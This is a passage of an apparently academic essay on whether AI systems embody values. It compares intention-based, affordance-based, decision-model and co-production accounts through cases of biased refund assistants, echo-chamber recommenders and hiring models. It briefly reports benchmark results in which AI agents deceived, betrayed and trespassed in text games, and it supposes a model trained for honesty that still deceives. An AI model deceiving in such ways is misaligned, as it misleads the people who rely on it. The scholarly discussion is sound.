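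The shop's system meets the second definition for the privacy of customer records, provided the staff also follow their own access rules. The model could open any record without the filter, so the system protects privacy because of a component that somebody designed for that purpose.

Equal treatment requires some arithmetic. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 5 per cent of valid claims from customers who write fluent English and 15 per cent of valid claims from those who do not. Of the customers it wrongly refuses, 60 per cent in the first group complain and 20 per cent in the second, and staff correct every mistake they review. The shares of valid claims that remain refused are then

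0.05 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.02 for fluent writers, and

0.15 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.12 for the others.

The complaints rule helps both groups, but the gap between them is still ten percentage points. The relative gap has grown, since less fluent customers were three times as likely to lose a valid claim before the review and are six times as likely afterwards. The staff have followed the rule perfectly, so they are not to blame for the result. The system does not embody equal treatment, because it does not treat the two groups equally.

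Suppose that the shop, for the sake of equal treatment, changes the rule so that staff review every refusal, whether or not the customer complains. With equally careful reviewers, both figures fall to zero. The system then embodies equal treatment, at least for valid claims, because of one institution designed for that purpose, although the model is no fairer than before. Van de Poel thinks that institutions will often be a good place to make such a repair, since they regulate both how people deal with each other and how they use the technology. Here, the shop needs enough staff to read every refusal, so it will lose some of the savings from the assistant.

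### Policies that a language model can read

The written refund policy is harder to classify than the other parts. Van de Poel argued in 2020 that artificial agents cannot follow institutions directly, because institutions are social constructs, which such agents cannot perceive. In his view, someone first has to translate an institution into computer code. But the shop can now paste the policy it gives its staff into the model's instructions, and the model will act on it. The agents in the naming game also received the game's rules in ordinary language, and they did well when Ashery and colleagues tested their comprehension.

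One could defend Van de Poel by saying that the policy becomes a technical norm when it enters the model. The software converts the policy's words into numbers that alter the probability of each word the model produces, and the whole process is causal. The same document would then be an institution for the staff and a technical norm for the model. Noriega and Plaza instead distinguish values that designers build into an agent's own decision-making from values that they build into coordination mechanisms, which can govern both humans and artificial agents. On their scheme, the policy could be a single mechanism for both the staff and the model.

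The other possibility is that language models really do follow institutions. For this they would need something like the shared expectations on which institutions rest. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, looked for such expectations in populations of twelve agents over twenty rounds. In each round, the agents formed groups of four. Each agent received ten tokens and decided how many, c, to put into a common fund, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. An agent's payoff was

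10 − c + 1.6 · (sum of the group's contributions) / 4.

An agent therefore got back only 0.4 tokens for each token it contributed, although the group as a whole gained. After each round, the agents privately reported how much they thought others typically gave and how much they thought one should give.

The reports predicted behaviour to some extent. Other things being equal, an agent gave about 0.21 tokens more in the next round for every token by which its contribution fell short of its report of what one ought to give, and about 0.17 more for every token short of its report of what was typical. In GPT-4o-mini, one of the four small models in the study, reports of what one ought to give had no detectable effect. But the program also inserted the reports into the agents' later prompts, and simply asking for them raised contributions in all four models. An agent may have adjusted its contribution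 because it had just read a number, not because it expected anything of anyone. Muralidharan and colleagues warn against treating the reports as direct evidence of what a model represents internally. It is therefore safer for now to classify the policy as a technical norm when the model reads it.

This classification exposes a weakness in the system-level definitions. The permission filter simply executes its norms, but a model may follow a written policy only some of the time. When Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat stored memories only as references and to decide independently, the average unsafe rate across their models fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent.

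Van de Poel's definitions depend on what would happen if everyone and everything in the system followed the relevant rules. This assumption is reasonable for staff, since a good rule does not become a bad one because an employee ignores it, but it makes the test far too easy for a language model. The shop could write "treat equally good claims equally" at the top of its policy, and a system that always followed the policy would by definition treat claims equally, however the real model treated people who write poor English. The model's unreliability is a property of a component that one company designed and another chose to use, so a tester should assume compliance only from people and measure how the model behaves with the policy in its instructions. The 15 per cent of valid claims that the model refuses then count against the system, unless another component corrects the refusals.

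## Deciding whether an unintended value is embodied

The online shop cannot say that its system embodies equal treatment if its assistant refuses valid claims far more often when customers write poor English. It is harder to say whether the system embodies the corresponding disvalue, unfairness, because nobody designed it to be unfair. Van de Poel raised this difficulty for his own account with the example of a recommender system, a program that chooses what to show each user of a video site or news service. Its designers want it to serve its customers, but it keeps encouraging echo chambers, in which people meet little besides opinions they already hold, and so contributes to untruth and disrespect.

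### The recommender and the duty to redesign

This can happen without anyone misusing the system. Suppose a video site starts by offering a user equal numbers of videos from the two sides of a political dispute. She watches 60 per cent of the videos from her own side and 50 per cent of the others. After each round, the site retrains the recommender, which then offers videos from the two sides in proportion to what she watched. The ratio of her own side's videos to the other side's grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 each time, so after n rounds it is

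rₙ = 1.2ⁿ.

After ten rounds, the ratio is about 6.2, and 86 per cent of the videos she sees come from her own side. After twenty rounds, 97 per cent do. Real recommenders are more complicated, and it takes research to find out how strongly a particular one isolates its users. But the user in this example only watched videos she liked, as the designers wanted her to.

Under Van de Poel's definition, the recommender does not embody untruth or disrespect, because its designers intended neither. He admits this might seem mistaken. Dropping the requirement of intention would change the result, but he thinks a bread knife would then embody the disvalue of killing, since people can kill with it. Almost anything can be used to do harm, so artifacts would embody far too many values.

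But a definition that kept only the use question would still exclude the knife, since stabbing is not proper use, and it would include the recommender. It would also include many accidental effects. Commuter trains, for instance, would embody education because they give passengers time to read. Another reason Van de Poel keeps intention is that he wants an account that bears on design. The people who write ethical codes for AI mostly hope to influence how others design it.

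Van de Poel deals with the recommender by appealing to redesign, a deliberate change to a system or its use plan after its first design. Langdon Winner remarked that unintended consequences are usually "not not intended", meaning that designers don't aim at them but take no steps to rule them out. Van de Poel argues that failing to rule them out is no longer acceptable when a system does harm systematically. Designers and users eventually acquire an obligation to avoid the harm, and therefore to design for the opposite value. He prefers to say that the recommender fails to embody truthfulness and respect, rather than that it embodies untruth and disrespect.

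A teaspoon also fails to embody truthfulness, but that is not a flaw in a teaspoon. The recommender is different because its designers ought to make it serve truthfulness, and they ought to do so because of the harm. We therefore learn little from the verdict once we know about the harm. Van de Poel also leaves open how much harm is needed to create the obligation. The hardest case for him is a company that learns about the echo chambers and keeps the system unchanged because it is profitable. The company foresees the harm but may not be aiming at it. It has violated its duty to redesign, yet on a strict reading of the definition, its recommender still embodies no disvalue.

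### Klenk's objections

The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks the problem is requiring intention. When design records are missing, investigators often cannot tell what the designers intended. The designers may also have disagreed. One engineer may have favoured a feature of the recommender because they wanted it to inform people, while another favoured the same feature because they wanted to keep people watching.

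Copies raise a further problem. Klenk imagines a designer who documents her intentions for a prototype, and a second maker who reproduces it exactly but documents different intentions. This could easily happen with AI models. Suppose one company trains a model to be safe for children and publishes the parameters, and another company releases an identical copy only because it is free. It would be odd if the first model embodied child safety and the second, which gives the same answers, did not. Van de Poel could reply that the copy is safe because the first company worked to make the original safe. This seems right, but then the second company's intentions do not matter, and an investigator has to decide in each case how far back to trace a model's history.

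Designers' intentions may still matter to what an artifact embodies, even if they are hard to find out, and Klenk does not claim to have refuted Van de Poel's account. But Van de Poel wants his account to help people check whether AI systems respect values, and it will be of limited help to a customer or regulator who cannot find out what the designers intended.

Klenk's other main objection, which he calls the "original sin" objection, is that on this account embodied values could never change. If an artifact's value depends on what its designers intended, that value seems fixed from the start, since nobody can change the past. The only change the account allows, he argues, is that an artifact stops embodying a value when it can no longer contribute to it. Yet people often put old things to new uses, such as playing religious sermons on portable cassette players or rebuilding ordinary cars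 as low-riders.

What counts as valuable may also change. According to *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), sustainability became a core value in the design of energy technologies only following the energy transition. Engineers then designed wind turbines primarily for sustainability, and the turbines' noise raised separate concerns.

### Whether redesign lets values change

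Van de Poel, who co-wrote that article, accepts that values change after the first design. His answer to Klenk depends on the use plan, which he counts as part of the artifact. Some users follow the original plan, and others depart from it for their own purposes. A few work out a new plan and pass it on to other people, which Van de Poel counts as redesign even if the physical structure stays the same. Redesign adds to an artifact's history without altering its past. For example, somebody who distributes sermons on cassette and shows listeners how to play them has given the cassette player a new use plan, and the player together with this plan may now embody religious devotion.

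This answers Klenk for cases where people deliberately change how they use something and tell others about it, but it does not cover changes that nobody plans. Users of a video site may gradually come to rely on it for news, each for their own reasons, until the recommender has a large influence on what a country believes. Nobody has written a new use plan, so on Van de Poel's account the recommender embodies the same values as when people used it to find music.

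Approving of an effect does not amount to redesign either. Suppose a power company built a dam to produce cheap electricity and now advertises it as sustainable. The advertisement did not cause the dam's low emissions, so the dam still fails the requirement that it serve the value *because* somebody designed it to. If the company operates the dam differently to reduce emissions further, the dam may begin to embody sustainability, because the company's choices now affect its emissions.

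In Van de Poel's account, an artificial agent can also disembody a value through its own adaptations, without anyone intending it, but it can acquire an embodied value only if somebody designs for it. The same is true of many good things that people make. A safe bridge takes deliberate work to build, but it can become unsafe simply by rusting.

### Values as affordances

Klenk's own account uses affordances. The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. A firm, flat surface at knee height affords sitting, and since knee height differs between adults and children, a surface may afford sitting to one but not the other. An affordance is thus an action that an object makes possible or easy for certain users in certain conditions. On Klenk's account, an artifact x embodies a value V if and only if

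1. x affords an ability A to a set of subjects S in conditions C, and
2. there is reason to respond positively to A, which makes V a positive value, or negatively, which makes V a negative one.

An assault rifle, for example, affords easy killing. People have reason to oppose this, so the rifle embodies a disvalue, whatever its designers intended. It does so even if nobody fires it, because an affordance depends on what people could do, not on what they do. In Klenk's example, the local tools in Greenland afforded hunting even though stranded Europeans could not hunt with them because they did not know the techniques.

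The account's main advantage is that an assessor can apply it by studying the artifact and its users, without any record of the designers' intentions. Two identical copies of an artifact embody the same values in the same conditions. The values an artifact embodies can change if its users gain new abilities or its surroundings change.

The main worry about the affordance account is that it attributes too many values to artifacts. Klenk discusses a comic film in which a murderer takes many years to kill someone with a spoon. A spoon therefore affords killing, but it would be absurd to say that spoons and assault rifles embody the same disvalue to the same degree. Klenk answers that we should consider what an artifact affords normal people in normal circumstances. This means asking how many people could kill with it, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the required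 circumstances are. By this standard, a spoon has little negative value, if any. Klenk concedes that any definition of "normal" will probably rely on further judgements about what matters, but he hopes that a tacit understanding will be enough in practice.

Klenk's answer works for the spoon, but it works less well for the bread knife. Most adults could kill somebody with one in an ordinary kitchen if they tried. They very rarely try, but Klenk's standard concerns how likely they are to succeed if they do. If he also counted how often people try, the value of a knife would depend on how peaceful its owners were, which is close to what defenders of neutrality believe. He therefore seems committed to saying that a bread knife embodies a disvalue to some degree, as well as the good of preparing food. This may be acceptable, since airport staff confiscate bread knives regardless of what the makers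 intended.

The recommender is difficult for a different reason. Nobody on the video site is trying to get into an echo chamber, so it sounds odd to say that the recommender enables them to. Klenk often describes an affordance as making an outcome more likely for someone who aims at it, but he also allows for affordances for things that merely happen to a person. One of Gibson's examples is a cliff, which affords falling off. If a recommender can afford an echo chamber as a cliff affords a fall, it embodies a disvalue. Klenk's account needs this broader reading to cover learned systems, because many of the people these systems harm were only trying to watch a video or get a refund.

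### How strongly an artifact invites an action

An artifact can allow an action without making it more likely. A library, for example, lets a reader stick to one side of a dispute but does not keep handing her more books from that side. In *Artifacts and affordances*, Tollon (2021) accepts Klenk's objections to Van de Poel but argues that the affordance account has to explain why an artifact makes some actions more likely than others. He adds that an affordance can be more or less meaningful to a person, depending on her history, values and plans. One walker may see a forest path as a way out of the forest, while another sees it as the way home. He also argues that affordances differ in force, since some only invite an action and others demand it.

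To study force, Tollon suggests drawing on behavioural research into people's biases. He cites the United Kingdom's change to automatic enrolment in workplace pensions, which meant that workers had to opt out instead of opting in. Participation among eligible private-sector workers then rose by 37 per cent. He suggests that this approach could also be applied to recommenders that suggest problematic content. An engineer could, for example, compare users whose next video starts automatically with users who have to click on it. If the first group ends up watching a narrower range of videos, automatic play contributes to the force with which the site draws people into echo chambers.

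However, force depends on the person as well as the artifact. A rumour about a village mayor may fascinate the villagers and bore everyone else, so the same recommender would embody a disvalue strongly for some users and hardly at all for others. Tollon replies to this kind of worry that a glass of water affords drinking whether or not anyone is thirsty, and that thirst changes only how strongly the water attracts a person. But if the affordance is objective and its attraction is not, then the difference between the recommender and the library is not objective either.

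He also gives no scale for force, and his main example reintroduces intention. He says that an AK-47 demands lethal use more than a handgun does because its makers designed it to be as lethal as possible, while a handgun's makers may have intended it only for self-defence. An affordance account would do better to compare what the two weapons enable people to do.

### Values in how an agent ranks its options

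Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) argue in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that AI can embody values in a way that other technology, such as a knife or a library, cannot, because AI can rank options and choose among them. A recommender, for example, ranks thousands of options and picks a few. They adopt Pitt's view of values as endorsements that lead to action, under which a bridge cannot embody values. But an artificial agent pursues goals, ranks the available options and carries out the one it ranks highest. If the ranking comes from a model of morality, they conclude, the agent embodies the moral values in that model. They require an explicit representation of moral concepts, so a cash machine that shows the correct balance does not embody honesty, because it merely follows an instruction to show it.

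They discuss two ways of giving an agent such a model. One is an "artificial conscience", a language model that has learned from people's moral judgements to score how immoral an action is. The agent first estimates the reward it can expect from each action and then corrects the estimate. In simplified form,

Q′(a) = Q(a) − λ · m(a),

where Q(a) is the expected reward of action a, m(a) is its immorality score, and λ determines how much morality counts. Suppose an agent in a bookshop expects a reward of 5 for stealing a book and 3 for putting it back, and the conscience scores stealing at 2 and putting the book back at −1. With λ = 1, stealing comes to 5 − 2 = 3 and putting the book back comes to 3 + 1 = 4, so the agent puts it back. The other method, ethical prompting, simply instructs a language model to behave morally.

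The evidence comes from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, for which Pan and colleagues labelled the wrongdoing in 134 text-based adventure games. An agent with an artificial conscience committed less of ten kinds of wrongdoing than a similar agent without one, but more deception, betrayal and trespassing. An ethical prompt made an agent based on GPT-4 slightly worse on deception and better on everything else. These experiments date from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models, but they show that designers can change how an agent ranks its options by adding a moral component. However, an agent that deceives more than before can hardly embody honesty, so a tester would have to check each value separately.

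The designers of both methods intended the agents to behave morally. Swoboda and Lauwaert think this strengthens their case but take no position on whether intention is necessary. Their requirement of an explicit model is more problematic, because they also argue that a technology is not neutral if its design gives good reason to expect results in line with a value, and a cash machine's design gives excellent reason to expect a correct balance. It may also be hard to tell whether a neural network explicitly represents kindness or just tends to produce kind answers. Their account covers only desirable moral values, so it does not settle whether ranking videos by how long people are likely to watch them makes the recommender embody untruth.

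### Values that people attribute to a system

Defenders of the co-production view deny that artifacts embody values. This view, from science and technology studies, holds that technology and society continually shape each other. Its defenders take values to be what people consider important. They argue that values remain in people, who attribute them to technology in many different ways, and that it makes no sense to look for them in a string of zeros and ones. They suspect that talk of embedding values confuses a process with its product, since designers can take a value into account without the finished artifact having that value in it.

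Their best evidence is Lambrecht and Tucker's study of job advertising on a social network. An advertisement for jobs in science and engineering was deliberately worded to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it. The network auctioned each chance to show somebody an advertisement, and young women were expensive to reach because advertisers of consumer products competed for their attention. The program could produce this result without a preference for men, so engineers who searched only the code would have missed the cause. If the other advertisers had lost interest in young women, the gap would probably have shrunk without any change to the code.

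A second example is Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system. Its designers meant it to protect Israeli lives, but others see it as a tool of hegemony. If Hamas finds a tactic that gets more missiles through, the results change even though the code stays the same. Defenders of co-production ask whether the value has then left the system, and whether Hamas removed it. Van de Poel could answer that a system embodies a value relative to normal conditions. On this view, a surprise attack may prevent Iron Dome from realizing the value of protection, much as a race track prevents a speed bump from realizing its value. If the new tactic becomes normal and the system cannot cope with it, the system no longer embodies that value.

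The co-production view has more difficulty with harms that nobody has noticed. Before Obermeyer and colleagues' study, probably few people attributed racial bias to the hospital algorithm, but Black patients were already missing out on care. Defenders of the view accept that people have reasons for attributing values to artifacts, and that characteristics of the artifacts lead them to do so. Van de Poel and Klenk are trying to identify those characteristics. As Swoboda and Lauwaert point out, hardly anyone in this debate thinks that values are literally inside technology. Van de Poel also applies his definition to whole sociotechnical systems, which would include the auction and its rules, so the advertising case is not a strong objection to his definition.

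### Verdicts on four cases

The shop's assistant has a learned prejudice against customers who write poor English. Suppose developers train another model to answer customers briefly and correctly, and it also comforts people in distress and refers them to a member of staff, which the developers did not plan. Both models have a value disposition, a stable tendency of a trained model to favour or neglect a value, whatever its origin. The term leaves open whether the model embodies the value. The table below shows whether it does under each account, for these two models and for the bread knife and the recommender, assuming that training does not count as designing for everything a model learns.

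| Account | Bread knife: killing | Recommender: untruth | Learned prejudice: unfairness | Kinder model: kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Poel's intention account | No | No, but it fails to embody truthfulness | No, but it fails to embody fairness | No, unless somebody redesigns it for kindness |
| Klenk's affordance account | Yes, to some degree | Yes, if affordances include what merely happens to users | Yes, if one compares what it affords different groups | Yes |
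| Affordances graded by force | Weakly at most | Yes, as strongly as it draws users in | Yes, as strongly as it steers decisions | Yes, as strongly as it leads people to seek help |
| Decision-model account | No, because a knife decides nothing | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, if an explicit model of kindness guides its choices |
| Co-production view | No, people attribute it | No, people attribute it | No, people attribute it | No, people attribute it |

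The ability to get a refund is good for everyone who has it, so Klenk's verdict on the learned prejudice depends on comparing people. Only this comparison shows that fluent writers unfairly have more of this ability than others with equally good claims.

The dispute over whether the recommender embodies untruth or fails to embody truthfulness is largely verbal, because little remains of it once we stop using the word "embody". Van de Poel and Klenk agree that the recommender does harm in normal use, that nobody intended the harm, and that the company should do something about it. Klenk regards the two accounts as compatible, since an artifact might get some values from its designers' intentions and others from its affordances. The co-production view also differs less from Van de Poel's than it appears to, as long as both include the auction and the advertisers in the system that needs changing.

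The choice of words matters more in a rule. Suppose a regulator forbids systems that embody unfairness. Under Van de Poel's definition, the shop complies as long as nobody designed its assistant to be unfair, so an inspector would check the design records. Under Klenk's, the shop is breaking the rule, and an inspector would discover this by submitting equally good claims in fluent and poor English. A regulator who prefers Van de Poel's definition should therefore require systems to embody equal treatment. The shop would then fail under his definition too. To comply, it would have to show that it had both worked towards equal treatment and achieved it.

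The accounts also differ on when designers must act. Van de Poel's obligation to redesign arises when harm has become systematic, by which time the recommender may have misled many people. Klenk's account gives designers a reason to find out before release what their product will enable people to do, whether or not the designers want it. Van de Poel could also accept such a duty, but it does not follow from his definition.

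For the kinder model, the disagreement affects what a buyer can rely on. A buyer who only wants to know how the model treats people today can follow Klenk and test it. But no requirement protects the model's kindness, so the developers might remove it in the next round of training without noticing. A buyer who will still need a kind model next year should ask the developers to make kindness a requirement and to reject any version that falls short. If they do, later versions will be kind partly by design, and will embody kindness on Van de Poel's account too.

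## Deciding whether training counts as design

The verdicts on the shop's prejudiced assistant and on the kinder model rest on the assumption that training does not count as designing for everything a model learns. One could challenge this, because training is deliberate. Engineers choose the data and the objective, run the procedure and decide whether to keep the result. If this made them the designers of everything the model learns, they would have designed the assistant to be unfair, and Van de Poel's definition would no longer rule out the disvalue.

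But designing a thing differs from designing it *for* something. Kroes and van de Poel require at least an effort to give the artifact the capacity to serve the value V, and the effort engineers put into training may be unrelated to a particular value disposition. Whether the disposition meets the condition could depend on what the developers intended or, on a rival view, on why training produced it.

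### What the developers intended and knew

Suppose a company uses its past hiring records to train a model that ranks job applicants. The model ranks applicants from a poor district below equally qualified applicants from a rich one.

The developers may have specified how the model should treat the two districts. For example, they could have added a penalty to the training objective L:

L′(θ) = L(θ) + μ · (a − b)²

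Here a and b are the model's average scores for equally qualified applicants from the rich and the poor district, and μ determines how much a gap between them counts. Somebody worked for the sake of fairness, so the answer to the design question is yes, even though a computer found the parameters. The model may still fail the use question, since a small μ can leave the gap almost as wide as before. If the developers had instead trained the model to give lower scores to applicants from the poor district because they wanted to keep its residents out, they would have designed for unfairness.

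In another case, the developers expect the gap and release the model anyway. We can tell whether they intended it by asking if they would have counted its absence as a failure. A company that only wants a quick ranking would not, so it foresaw the gap without intending it. Technology and Society's *The Paradox of Technological Potential* similarly distinguishes unintended consequences, which nobody aimed at, from unanticipated ones, which nobody foresaw. This gap is unintended but anticipated, so on a strict reading it does not meet the design condition. That would change if the company began to rely on the gap, for instance by advertising it to employers who want fewer applicants from poor districts.

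Many developers never compare scores across districts, although doing so would have let them foresee the gap. They were negligent, even though they did not design the system to be unfair. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, object to the phrase "unintended consequences" because it lets people treat predictable harms as outside design. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, observes that design processes could include a step for assessing impacts, but not all do. A company that omits this step has little excuse for not knowing about such harms.

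Finally, there may be effects that no reasonable check would have revealed. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that harms and failures are by-products of basic choices about design, data and computing power, not unanticipated emergent behaviour. This is plausible for a model that learns from past hiring decisions, but too strong as a general claim. For instance, testing the agents in the naming game one at a time would not have revealed which letter a group would settle on. However, ignorance excuses a company only until somebody reports the effect. If the company then retrains on the same records, it has foreseen the effect and accepted it.

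Winner's remark that side effects are usually "not not intended" applies whether the developers accepted the gap, overlooked it or could not have known about it, so it doesn't distinguish careless developers from unlucky ones. Nor does it show that they designed for the side effect, since developers who didn't try to prevent an effect may not have been trying to produce it either. It does show that they made no effort to prevent it, and they owed the applicants that effort if they knew of the gap or should have known.

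### What training selects

Some philosophers explain purposes without appealing to anyone's intentions. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so only pumping is the function. In Ruth Millikan's related 1984 theory, a thing's "proper function" is roughly what its ancestors did that caused them to be copied. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can say it malfunctions.

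According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who use such functions to explain the mind usually understand them as what an item was selected for, by natural selection or a similar process. Training might be such a process. If the step size η is small, each step of gradient descent changes the loss, which is the value of L, by about the following sum over all the parameters θⱼ:

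ΔL ≈ −η · Σⱼ (∂L/∂θⱼ)².

No term in the sum can be negative, so each parameter that moves contributes to lowering the loss. Its new setting is there because of what it does, as Wright's formula requires. A parameter that never affects the loss stays at its random starting value. A model can also behave in ways that no training example tested, and the fact that the parameters behind such behaviour were selected does not mean the behaviour was. Unlike natural selection, training revises a single model instead of breeding from a population of rivals, but Wright's formula does not require rivals.

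Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this kind of theory to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world, which on their view requires that the states have functions involving the world. They consider it "less clear" that training includes the right kind of selection, but note that on some prominent theories learning is enough. They distinguish a language model's proximate function, which is to predict the next piece of text, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. They argue that when people prefer answers partly because the answers are true, post-training on those preferences gives the model the ultimate function of producing true statements.

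A trait can have a selected function and still often fail to perform it. Prey animals frequently react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm does them less harm than a missed attack. A model that training selected for honesty may likewise deceive people every day. A selected function could therefore replace only the design condition in the test for embodied values, and the model would still have to serve honesty when used properly. Klenk's affordance account needs no such replacement because it does not depend on how an artifact came about.

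### The postcode and the font

Suppose the company's records cover 800 equally qualified applicants, half from each district. It hired 30 per cent of those from the rich district and 10 per cent of those from the poor one. A model that ignores postcodes can do no better than to give everyone a score of 0.20, for an average squared error of 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. A model that uses postcodes can give scores of 0.30 and 0.10, and its error is

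½ (0.30 × 0.70) + ½ (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.15.

Training will therefore tend to produce a model that marks down the poor district.

The same model also gives low scores to CVs in a certain font. The company's software converts every CV to plain text, and in this font it misreads "fi" as a single unknown symbol. Past applicants who described themselves as "certified" did well, so the model gives credit for the word, but it misses the word in this font. Past applicants who used the font were hired as often as anyone else. Marking them down therefore made the model's predictions slightly worse, but there were too few of them for training to correct the mistake.

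To find out whether training selected a disposition, an engineer can remove its contribution to lowering the loss, keep everything else the same, and retrain. To test the postcode penalty, she can shuffle the postcodes among the 800 applicants. Each postcode then has a hiring rate of about 20 per cent, so using it does almost nothing to lower the loss. If the retrained model gives the same score to two applications that differ only in postcode, the original training selected the penalty. To test the font penalty, she can remove the few CVs in that font from the training data. The retrained model will still give credit for "certified" and still mark down new CVs in the font, so that disposition is a by-product. As with the spam filter, she should retrain several times.

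The test is whether a disposition lowered the loss during training, which may have little to do with whether the disposition makes sense. If the company had happened to reject everyone who used the font, marking them down would have lowered the loss, and the disposition would count as selected. The skin-lesion classifier's reliance on rulers counts as selected for the same reason. A by-product can also do as much harm as a selected disposition, since an applicant marked down for using the font is worse off either way.

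Another difficulty is that one feature can stand in for another. After the engineer shuffles the postcodes, the model may recognise applicants from the poor district by the names of their schools. She would be right that training had selected the use of postcodes, but the applicants would be no better off. A better test would target the disposition that matters, which is ranking people from the poor district lower. She can run this test by weighting the past decisions so that equally qualified applicants from both districts have the same hiring rate, and then retraining.

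Retraining a model from the beginning to test for each suspected disposition is affordable for a small hiring model, but hardly anyone can do it for a large language model. Developers of a large model could repeat only the post-training, or run the test on a smaller model. However, repeating the post-training does not show what pretraining selected, and a smaller model may have learned different things.

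### Selection for prediction is not selection for a value

Even a clean result does not show that training selected the postcode penalty for being unfair. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, illustrates the problem with a toy that sorts balls by dropping them through smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. Similarly, training selected the postcode penalty for predicting past hires. It would have produced the same penalty if applicants from the poor district had really been less qualified and the penalty had been fair.

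The objection holds for ordinary prediction, but it is weaker when the label is itself a judgement of people. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, recounts Kate Crawford's examination of ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled images on which researchers trained many vision models. Its "person" category had 2,833 subcategories, and a photograph of a young man drinking beer carried the label "alcoholic, boozer, soaker, souse". A model that learns to reproduce such labels lowers its loss by producing insulting judgements. The disrespect is hard to separate from what training selected, because the label itself expresses it.

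Post-training may also select for values, depending on why raters prefer some answers to others. The developers of the kinder model asked only for brief, correct answers, but the raters may have preferred comforting answers because they were kind. Training would then have selected for kindness even though the developers never considered it. Alternatively, the raters may have preferred answers that mentioned a member of staff because these looked more complete, and the same answers also happened to be comforting. To find out, the developers could retrain without the comparisons in which the preferred answer was also the kinder one, though they would have to check that this did not also remove most of the complete answers.

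If the raters favoured kindness for its own sake, then somebody did intend it. The raters are not the model's designers in the usual sense, but they responded to a value, and their responses shaped the product. Selection for a value, rather than for something that merely accompanies it, seems to require a person who responds to that value at some point. This may happen long before training, as when somebody chose the word "boozer". The theory of selected functions therefore widens the range of people whose intentions might count, but it gives little support to the idea that a model can embody a value nobody ever responded to.

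### A purpose without a purposer

Another objection is that selected functions don't show who, if anyone, is responsible. A heart has a function, but nobody gave it one and nobody has to answer for it when it fails. If training history alone could meet the design condition, a regulator might learn that a model embodies a value without learning whose decision to question. The fact that something has a function is also no reason to favour what it does. The function sets a standard for whether the thing is working, and a model that reproduces the prejudices of past managers may meet that standard perfectly.

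*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, goes further and denies that training history gives a model's parts the functions that determine what they represent. AI systems are artifacts, so the abstract derives their functions from people's purposes. A system has a "deployment function" to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A component has the function of doing F if it contributes to the system's function by doing F, even if nobody knows about the component. The Romans made concrete that was unusually durable in seawater, without knowing that certain minerals in it formed plates that resist fracture. According to the abstract, forming these plates was still the minerals' function, because it made the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

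The abstract is about representation, but the Roman example also helps with learned values. Developers who work to make a model kind, and succeed, can have designed it for kindness without knowing which parameters are responsible. The example doesn't extend to values that nobody wanted. If the hiring company uses its model to find good employees, the postcode penalty has a deployment function only if it helps to find them, and a penalty that merely copies old decisions doesn't help. If the company wants to imitate its managers, the penalty does have a function, but the company can then be asked to answer for that purpose. One weakness of the proposal is that it includes every user's purposes. A swindler who writes letters with a chatbot would give it the function of fraud, the kind of verdict Van de Poel wanted to avoid for the bread knife.

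### Choosing the objective is a design act

Training differs from natural selection in that people choose what it favours. The company could have trained its model to predict how well employees were doing after two years instead of whom its managers had hired. Different applicants would then have got jobs, so the choice bears on values.

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied how researchers justify such choices. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and annotated over 3,500 sentences for the qualities the papers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 per cent of the papers, generalization in 89 per cent and efficiency in 84 per cent. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight per cent mentioned no societal need, and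 only two papers mentioned possible negative effects. The annotators agreed only moderately on which values each paper contained (κ = 0.45), but this is very unlikely to reverse such large differences. The figures are now dated, and they show what researchers valued in their work, which may differ from what they had reason to value.

Researchers' values also affect which models they keep. Developers usually train several versions of a model and deliberately select the one that scores best on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) points out that benchmarking does not account for a model's efficiency. A developer who relies on such a benchmark may discard a version that uses half the electricity because it scores slightly lower, without ever deciding that electricity use doesn't matter.

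One might expect more care from researchers who set out to give models human values. Smart and colleagues annotated 94 papers on this subject from 2016 to 2024. In their count, 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82 per cent used people's preferences as a stand-in. The first figure is rough, since pairs of annotators agreed on that question only about 75 per cent of the time, with an average κ of 0.22. But the reliance on preferences is easy to see in a standard formula for post-training, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a single score s, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

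P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

If 60 per cent of raters prefer a comforting answer to a blunt one, the comforting answer's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, whether they preferred it for being kind, long or flattering. Developers who train on this score alone have decided to ignore the raters' reasons, which makes it harder to establish later that training selected for kindness.

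Even so, a choice that affects a value is not always made for the sake of that value. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, examine whether researchers in medical imaging should adapt a large pretrained model or train their own from scratch. They repeatedly ask what could motivate each answer, and what could motivate that motive. A researcher may adapt an existing model because it needs less data, and she may want to use less data to publish faster or to make research possible in poorer countries. Their theoretical method shows that the same technical decision can serve different final values, but not how common each motive is. An investigator who finds in the records only the hiring company's decision to predict past hires knows that somebody made a choice affecting the applicants, but not whether anyone meant it to promote or undermine fairness.

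## A worked case: algorithmic bias

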